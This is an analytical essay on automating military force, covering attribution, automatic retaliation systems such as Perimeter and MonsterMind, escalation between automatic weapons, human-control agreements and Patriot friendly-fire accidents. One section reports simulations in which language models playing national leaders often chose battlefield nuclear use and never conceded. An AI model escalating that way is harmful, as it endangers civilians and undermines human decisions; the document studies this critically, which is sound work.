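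An American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of the harm a fault could do with the amount of control the software has to decide how rigorously engineers must check the software. More autonomy over a dangerous function requires more work to show that it is reliable (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022, *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*). A defensive system could also use severity during operation by referring every shot that might hit a crewed aircraft to a person for review when there is time, even if the classifier is 99% confident that the object is a drone.

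## Attribution and automatic retaliation

Attribution means deciding who launched or ordered an attack. A ship can shoot down a missile without knowing who sent it, but the crew has to know where the missile came from to destroy the launcher. A government has to know who gave the order before it can punish the state responsible.

| Response | What the defender must know | What the defender can ignore |
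|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | That it is a threat, and where it is going | Where it came from and who sent it |
| Blocking a cyberattack | Which traffic is harmful | Who is behind it |
| Firing at a launch point | Where the launcher is now, and who is near it | Who gave the order |
| Punishing a state | Who gave the order, and for whom | The exact launch point |

Radar can often find a launch point within seconds, but finding out who ordered the launch may take intercepted messages, captured equipment or informants, and some doubt usually remains. Suppose analysts are 95% sure which country a missile came from. If it did come from that country, they are 80% sure that the country's armed forces fired it, and if the armed forces did, 90% sure that the government gave the order. The chance that they are right on all three points is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%. A reprisal that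 depends on all three therefore has almost a one-in-three chance of resting on a mistake, even though each judgement looks fairly safe on its own.

### Drones launched from a third country

Suppose twenty drones cross the border from a neutral country and head for an air base. The base can shoot them down immediately, but deciding what to do about the field they took off from is much harder. The neutral government may have ordered the attack, quietly allowed it, or known nothing about a truck that foreign agents had parked there. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from trucks inside Russia, so software that treated the country of launch as the attacker would have blamed Russia.

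A strike on the field would hit neutral territory, probably after the truck's crew had left. It would protect the base only if more drones were waiting to take off. If they were, the defender would have a better reason to strike, but it could also ask the neutral government to send police. The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from there, although many states reject this claim. Even under that rule, someone has to find out, from sources other than radar, whether the neutral government is willing and able to act.

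### A launcher beside a school

Counter-battery fire is aimed at a gun or rocket launcher that has just fired. A radar follows the incoming shell or rocket for part of its arc, and a computer traces the arc back to the launch point. The defender doesn't need to know who ordered the attack, because destroying the weapon stops it from firing again.

Militaries are under pressure to automate return fire because launcher crews fire and drive away. If a crew needs 60 seconds to leave, the radar and computer take 10, and the returning shell flies for 40, a person has 10 seconds to decide. The U.S. Army has prototyped sending launch detections directly to weapons that can strike the launch site.

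Suppose the launcher is 80 metres from a school. If half of the radar's estimates fall within 50 metres of the true launch point, and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction, about 17% of the estimates will be more than 80 metres off. Better radar would reduce that figure but would not show whether there are children in the building or whether the launcher has already gone.

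Commanders can mark a school on a map as a place where automatic counter-fire is forbidden. Once the enemy notices this, it has a reason to park more launchers beside schools, so somebody must be able to make exceptions. The law of war allows an attack on a launcher beside a school unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A person might reasonably fire at night, when the school is empty, or choose a smaller weapon.

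Holding fire may be less dangerous against a launcher than against an incoming missile. A ship that doesn't fire at the missile may be hit. If a battery doesn't fire at the launcher, it may shoot again, but the defence then gets another chance to intercept the rocket. Good interceptors therefore weaken the case for automatic counter-fire.

### MonsterMind and the borrowed address

In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired about a programme called MonsterMind. According to Zetter (2014), its algorithms would search huge stores of metadata (records of communications rather than their content) to learn what normal network traffic looks like and pick out attacks. Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, quotes Wired's description of the next step, in which the software would automatically block an attack from entering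 the country. Similar blocking programs had existed for decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports that MonsterMind's new capability was firing back without human involvement.

Snowden objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. In The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014), he describes someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". An attacker can do this by taking over the hospital's computers and sending the attack through them. To trace the attack to its real source, investigators would need the hospital's records, and then perhaps those of another hijacked machine in another country.

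The objection applies more strongly to cyberattacks than to rockets. Counter-battery fire at least aims at the place a rocket was launched from, but automatic retaliation over a network may hit someone who had no weapon. It also does nothing to deter an attacker who can redirect the retaliation to someone else. An attacker could even use MonsterMind to harm Russia by staging an attack on the United States that seemed to come from Russia.

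Blocking avoids this problem. It may cut off the hospital's innocent traffic along with the attack, but that is easy to undo. It would make sense to let software block harmful traffic automatically while people decide whether to strike back. The public evidence about MonsterMind comes from Snowden, gives few details, and describes a system that the NSA was planning or developing. It doesn't show that the system ever retaliated.

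### Perimeter

Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case, because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could call the missiles back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated it with Perimeter, a system also known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone turned it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

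By this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but kept a human in the loop, since no missile would fly until the officer acted. The officer could refuse, but would have had little information to base a refusal on, because superiors would have been out of contact and the sensors would have been the only evidence of what had happened outside.

Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion but couldn't identify whose bomb caused it. In the 1980s a Soviet officer might have assumed the bomb was American. That assumption is less safe now, with nine nuclear-armed states and the possibility of an accident or a stolen weapon.

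### The argument that a certain reply deters

Few people want to automate nuclear launches completely. In 2019, though, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own. The general argument has four premises:

1. A state will not strike first if it is sure of a devastating reply.
2. A surprise attack might kill the leaders who would order the reply, or cut them off from their forces. Lowther and McGiffin think that hypersonic and stealthy missiles make this more likely.
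3. Leaders who survived might not retaliate, since doing so could no longer save their country.
4. An automatic system would still work without the leaders and would not hesitate.

The conclusion is that automatic retaliation makes a reply certain and so makes an attack less likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys in Britain to test how people respond to automated nuclear threats. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, those who read about the computer put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose such a NATO response (20% against 11%). A second survey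 of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, again found that the automated threat was more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third survey, of 117 Members of Parliament, respondents thought a launch was about equally likely whether Putin (38.5%) or the computer (39.1%) made the decision. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they gave way to a machine.

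This modestly supports the idea that automation makes threats work better. It supports automatic retaliation as a deterrent less strongly, because the surveys described a country using a nuclear threat to protect an invasion, not to prevent a nuclear attack on itself. The respondents also weren't responsible for a real decision. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, which would be a reason for any government to avoid building one.

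### False alarms, false signals and lost time

Deterrence probably needs less certainty than the first premise requires. A government that expects to lose its largest cities if the other side retaliates has good reason not to attack, even if the chance of retaliation is only 80%. There are also other ways to deal with the second premise. Submarines are hard to find and can retaliate days later, and British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. This keeps retaliation possible without a person or machine having to decide in minutes.

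The larger problem is with the fourth premise. An automatic system is certain to retaliate whenever its sensors report an attack, whether or not there has been one. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on as a real attack. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with so few missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

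Petrov used knowledge that the satellite data did not contain about how a real war would probably begin. An engineer could now write a rule that discounts warnings of five missiles, but the next false alarm might show 200. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators selected information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

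Petrov's false alarm would not have triggered Perimeter, because Perimeter checked for actual explosions and a dead communications link. These two conditions make a false alarm much less likely, but they aren't independent, since a single accidental explosion could also destroy the link.

A rough calculation shows how reliable such a system would have to be. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that automatic retaliation would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it launched by mistake more often than that, it would cause more nuclear attacks than it prevented. To show with 95% confidence that mistaken launches were rarer than that, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without one. They could run simulations instead, but these would cover only the faults that the engineers had thought of.

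Enemies can also create false signals. Someone who broke into a retaliation system could try to start a war between two other countries, or disable the system before attacking. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran wargames with officers, officials and academics from around the world, and many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary.

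Finally, automatic retaliation removes the time in which leaders might bargain. A government can accept an explanation or an apology, agree to a ceasefire, or decide that one missile was an accident. Software that launches when a condition is met can't do any of this unless its designers planned for it. The Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that RAND (2020) describes as a retaliatory weapon, might also be impossible to recall if the two governments made peace after its launch. It would travel at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, so a 7,000-kilometre journey would take nearly three days, and radio barely works under water.

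The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and a secret system can't deter a foreign enemy. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later gave a different reason for building it. If Soviet leaders knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would not have to launch on a warning that might be false. This is a better argument than the one about certainty, because the system would give people more time. Missile submarines serve the same purpose without an automatic trigger.

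### Promises to keep humans in control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Including the actions that inform the decision matters because a president who relies on a false warning has only formal control.

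Congress later put part of this into law. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises a provision of the defence act for 2025 under which AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, and presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons must still require positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy labelled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, so it is weaker than a ban. A later Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

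The main US agreement with China is a single sentence from 16 November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The agreement rules out a computer that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but not software that recommends a launch to a president with six minutes to decide. Neither country agreed to inspections, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of software apart.

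In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the understanding more narrowly, as covering major strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

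The two descriptions have different consequences for air defence. If the understanding covers only major strikes, it doesn't affect a ship that automatically shoots down missiles. If it requires human involvement in every military decision that uses AI, the ship may be violating the understanding, unless the captain's earlier choice to switch on automatic mode counts as involvement. Governments that want to protect both nuclear restraint and missile defence should say explicitly that interception is a separate matter.

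A day before Bessent spoke, Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. The three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But their statement included no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A definition of human control would be a practical subject for the dialogue.

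### When both sides use automatic weapons

Suppose two rival warships are 50 kilometres apart, and each automatically shoots down anything that looks like an incoming missile. The first ship mistakenly destroys the second ship's patrol drone. If both ships can fire only at objects in the air, the automatic exchange probably ends there. The second ship might shoot at the first ship's interceptor, but once its own interceptor misses or explodes, the first ship has nothing left to fire at.

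Automatic counter-fire changes this. The second ship traces the interceptor to its launch point and fires an anti-ship missile. The first ship tries to shoot that down and fires back at the second. Let r be the average number of new attacks that each attack provokes. If r stays below 1, one mistaken shot leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − r)

attacks, including the first. With r = 0.1, as might be the case if the ships mostly just intercept, the total is about 1.1. With r = 0.5 it is 2, and with r = 0.9 it is 10. If r is 1 or more, the average exchange has no natural limit, and it continues until somebody steps in or a ship runs out of missiles or sinks. If each reply takes a minute, ten attacks could happen before either government had even learned of the first.

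Stock markets have had a similar accident. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Prices recovered, but deaths from an automatic exchange of fire would be permanent. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once, while no authority can make two rival navies stop firing. A paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warns that combat too fast for people to follow could make escalation harder to control and wars harder to end.

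Ships that only intercept can still cause a crisis. If the patrol drone had been an aircraft with ten people aboard, the second country's leaders might have retaliated, but they would have made that decision themselves, possibly after hearing an explanation. The danger of an automatic chain comes mainly from counter-fire, so a navy could remove most of that danger by preventing the systems that locate launchers from sending firing commands to the weapons that strike them. One navy can do this alone. In the example, r would drop sharply even if only one ship required a human decision before counter-fire, because every second step in the chain would then wait for a person.

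### What people and language models did in simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND Corporation wargame in which people played governments that had autonomous weapons. In the game, the speed of these systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how autonomously their weapons operated. An opponent can misread such a signal, because a fleet that switches to automatic mode to protect itself may look as if it is preparing to attack.

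This was one game, played before today's AI existed, and the players had to imagine how the weapons would behave. It can show how an accidental escalation could happen, but not how likely one is. Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as national leaders in 21 games between two nuclear-armed states, 329 turns in all. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

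| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Neither of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks was deliberate. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical fault or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both choices were already extreme, and the accidents turned them into all-out war. If an automatic weapon fired by mistake, the other side would likewise see an attack without knowing it was unintended.

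The games also suggest that threats are unreliable. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and no model ever made a concession. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal for GPT-5.2, which used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. The games also had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat a crisis as a contest.

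Jensen and colleagues got more cautious answers in a much larger test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They gave each version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8% to 22% of answers, but chose to use them in less than 2%. The models had no opponent and answered each question separately, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games.

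The answers weren't stable, though. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who received one recommendation therefore could not tell whether the same model would advise the opposite if asked again. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real policy differences between the countries.

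The test was multiple choice and in English, and it had no human answers for comparison. The models couldn't ask for more information or propose talks with conditions. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. Most importantly, neither experiment simulated an air defence system. The results are evidence about the risk of taking advice from a language model in a crisis, and only indirectly about software that assigns interceptors to missiles.

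### How interception can give leaders time

Some of the arguments against automatic retaliation don't apply to automatic interception. A successful interception prevents damage without anyone needing to know who was responsible, and it leaves the government free to investigate. Leaders may feel that they have to respond the same night if a missile destroys a barracks, but they can wait for evidence if an interceptor destroys the missile over the sea.

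Successful interception may have contributed to Israel's restraint in April 2024. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of the drones and missiles that Iran had launched, and President Biden urged Israel to treat the defence as a victory. Israel's reply six days later was small. More missiles got through when Iran attacked again that October, and Israel then struck Iran much harder, though it still waited more than three weeks. Two attacks are too few to show that interception caused the restraint, especially since American pressure and Israel's wider plans also differed between them.

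Interceptors can make a conflict more dangerous in other ways. A government that trusts its defenses may be more willing to attack, and its rivals may build more missiles to get past them. A false engagement can start the crisis that the system was meant to prevent. These are reasons to limit automatic interception, but they don't make it equivalent to retaliation.

Interception gives leaders time to find out who launched an attack. To preserve that time, designers have to separate interception from retaliation. An AI supervisor may need to estimate a launch point to aim a radar or warn a town, and it can pass that estimate to a human commander, but it should have no means of ordering a strike. Otherwise, the software could fire at the launcher while leaders were still finding out who had used it.

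Even a very good defence would give leaders little extra time in a large nuclear attack, since Russia could launch hundreds of missiles at once. To have more time to decide, leaders would need forces that can survive the attack and wait for an order.

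## Whether supervisors can catch the machine's errors

A veto saves a friendly jet only if the supervisor notices that the machine is wrong. The earlier calculation of when a human check is worth the delay used an invented figure, that the supervisor catches half of all false engagements. The real rate depends on how well people monitor a machine that is nearly always right.

### Boredom, trust and lost practice

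Supervisors become less vigilant when the machine rarely makes errors. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the home of the US Army's air defence school, asked how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation gives operators less to do but often more indicators to watch.

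A rough calculation shows how long the boredom can last. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 60 Patriot batteries in the 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 900 days that a battery spent on watch. At that rate, a single battery would go almost two and a half years between such errors. (Wrong labels that didn't end in a shot were more common.)

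Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cowen and Williams write that people tend to supervise automation in whatever way takes the least mental effort, because they believe its analysis is better than their own. That belief is often correct, which makes the bias hard to correct. Suppose the software mislabels one track in 1,000, and a supervisor who judges the same data independently gets one in 20 wrong. When the two disagree, the software is right about 98% of the time. A supervisor who defers to it is usually right, but will let the rare fatal error through. To do better than deferring, the supervisor needs evidence that the software doesn't have.

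People also lose the skill and awareness they need to take over. Hawley writes that operators who have been watching rather than controlling are slower to notice and act on something abnormal. He thinks Vane's "minute of panic" refers to the scramble to work out what is happening. Over months, operators may forget how to do the job by hand. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which the skill matters most are difficult to simulate.

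### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen instantly.

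The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The criteria in Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The missile battery could query the encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in either mode.

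The crew was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry judged that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, much longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that a destroyer commander had in the Red Sea. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not Iraq's weapons or how to spot a false alarm. According to a book that Bode and Watts cite, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified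 it as its path changed.

American investigators put more weight on the transponder. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

It is uncertain which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests a person gave the command. But Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew had time to prevent the shot but little reason to think it was a mistake.

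### The F-16 that fired on a battery

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one, so in this case the pilot misidentified the air defence.

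StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but gives no source. If this is true, the human was out of the loop, because nobody was at the console to stop a launch.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in effect put a human back in the loop.

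On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile too, and its crew concluded that it was aimed at them. Each report made the other operators "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

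According to Hawley, the tactical director, who was running the battle from battalion headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it. The first available launcher fired, killing White.

According to the official summary, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. In the official version, operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile. As the interceptor neared that point, its own seeker switched on to search for a missile and detected the F/A-18. He has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

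If Hawley is right, the precaution that followed the first accident contributed to the second. Because of it, an order that normally meant "prepare" had the effect of "fire", and the crew had to remember which mode the system was in to know what the order would do. The control that releases a weapon should do nothing else, and the console should show what will happen when someone uses it.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight. US Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Its investigation had also found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary gave no details.

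### How Patriot crews came to trust the machine

Hawley traces the problem to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once someone authorised it to start, Safeguard's computer ran the battle mostly without human input. That made sense at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Engineers adapted its logic for Patriot's automatic mode, but Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

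When Patriot entered service, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army was confident after the war. It then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the view that the accidents were predictable. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic operation and the training to trust the software.

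Crews could trust Patriot and still risk shooting down friendly aircraft. According to the board's figures, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were false. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 flights. As in the earlier classifier example, the share of false engagements was high because enemy missiles were so scarce. The board concluded that Patriot's way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

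Some of the faults were known before the war. The board wrote that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing also said electronic identification had shown "low reliability".

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to show how flaws in procurement and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually finalizes a system's requirements early and leaves most realistic testing until development is nearly complete. By the time operators discover that a display confuses them, there is rarely money or time to redesign it.

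After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and, fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley says perhaps the most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, and that the Army still moved people on before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

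### What experiments have measured

Accident inquiries can't say how often supervisors catch errors, but experimenters can, since they know when the machine is wrong.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple simulator and watch for engine faults that an automated detection system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught far fewer of these faults than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Participants caught the missed faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that divided attention causes much of the problem. However, each session lasted 30 minutes, much less than a watch at a Patriot console.

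*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that warned them of problems and told them what to do. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while students without it missed about 3% of the same problems. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

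If an air defence supervisor did no better than the students and caught only 35% of wrong recommendations, a human check would be less useful than the earlier example assumed. With the same numbers for harm and certainty, checking would reduce total harm only if it prevented fewer than about 3.7% of good interceptions, down from about 5%. But the students were not trained crews, and no lives depended on their answers. A soldier might check more carefully because lives are at stake, or less carefully for fear of being hit.

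*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a reason to avoid very short training courses, but a survey of the public can't show what a crew would do under attack.

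In the pilot study *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated French Rafale fighter, bombing ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding missiles. In one condition, an AI recommended when it should take control of the aircraft's height and heading, and the participant could accept or refuse.

| Help available | Mission score | Missed strikes | Reported workload, out of 20 |
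|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| An autopilot that the participant switched on | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| An AI that recommended when to take over | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

Participants also reported feeling more alert with the AI, which is encouraging because boredom is one of the main worries about automation. But the averages would fit as few as eight flights in each condition, in which case the autopilot and the AI might differ by a single missed strike. Everyone flew the conditions twice in the same order, with the AI last each time, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Most importantly, the results include how people performed with help but not how often they refused a bad recommendation.

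### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions. They say operators can't deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex, and that decades of small upgrades have left people with less to decide. They also worry that each state's practice makes this seem normal, which could undermine attempts at the United Nations to write human control into law.

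They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand the system, understand the situation, and be able to question a particular choice. They want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's own output so that they can question its choices.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had not been trained for false alarms, their equipment showed them little of the wider picture, and the Army had taught them to trust the system's label, so having a minute to decide was not much use. The F/A-18 case shows that understanding a system includes knowing what mode it is in.

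The main defence of current practice is that people control much more than single shots. Bode and Watts acknowledge that states limit what these systems fire at and where and when they operate, and that an operator can usually override them. Such control can be strong. In 2003, an Air Force order stopped every Patriot in the theatre from firing without permission. But the order was a blunt measure that protected friendly aircraft by giving up most of the defence against ballistic missiles, and it came after three people had died.

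Another defence of automation is that crews make mistakes without it too. Ramos made one in Afghanistan, and the crew of the Vincennes misread data that their computer had recorded correctly. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that crews who interfere too much can also cause failures.

These are good reasons to keep automatic modes, but they don't show that supervisors catch errors. A commander who limits automatic fire to ballistic missiles has made a real decision, yet the F/A-18 was lost to an engagement of that type. So Bode and Watts are largely right that the veto over a single shot is "meaningless" when the crew has seconds and no independent evidence. They carefully limit this claim to specific decisions, and it would go too far if applied to the other controls.

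Their claim that states have accepted this reduced role is also weaker. The Air Force's order, the Army's new training and the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control were all reactions against that role, even if Hawley considers the results inadequate.

Bode and Watts propose making the three requirements law, but this would be difficult for the fastest threats. A strict rule would forbid firing when nobody has time to question the machine's choice, which might leave a city undefended against ballistic missiles. A state could meet the first two requirements in every case, since they depend on training, equipment and communications it can provide before an attack. It could then reserve exceptions to the third for threats that leave no time, and accept that in those cases the firing limits must replace the veto.

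### Training with planted errors

Hawley recommends giving crews "tough cases" instead of rote drills. Trainers could secretly plant wrong labels in an exercise, such as a missile's symbol on a friendly jet, and count how many the crew catches.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the computer in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. But the training didn't completely stop people from relying on the computer too much, and plant operators usually have more time to check than crews facing a missile. The Army also saw incidents continue in tests after it had added the 2003 cases to its training. Crews may learn to recognise the errors they have practised without getting much better at noticing new ones.

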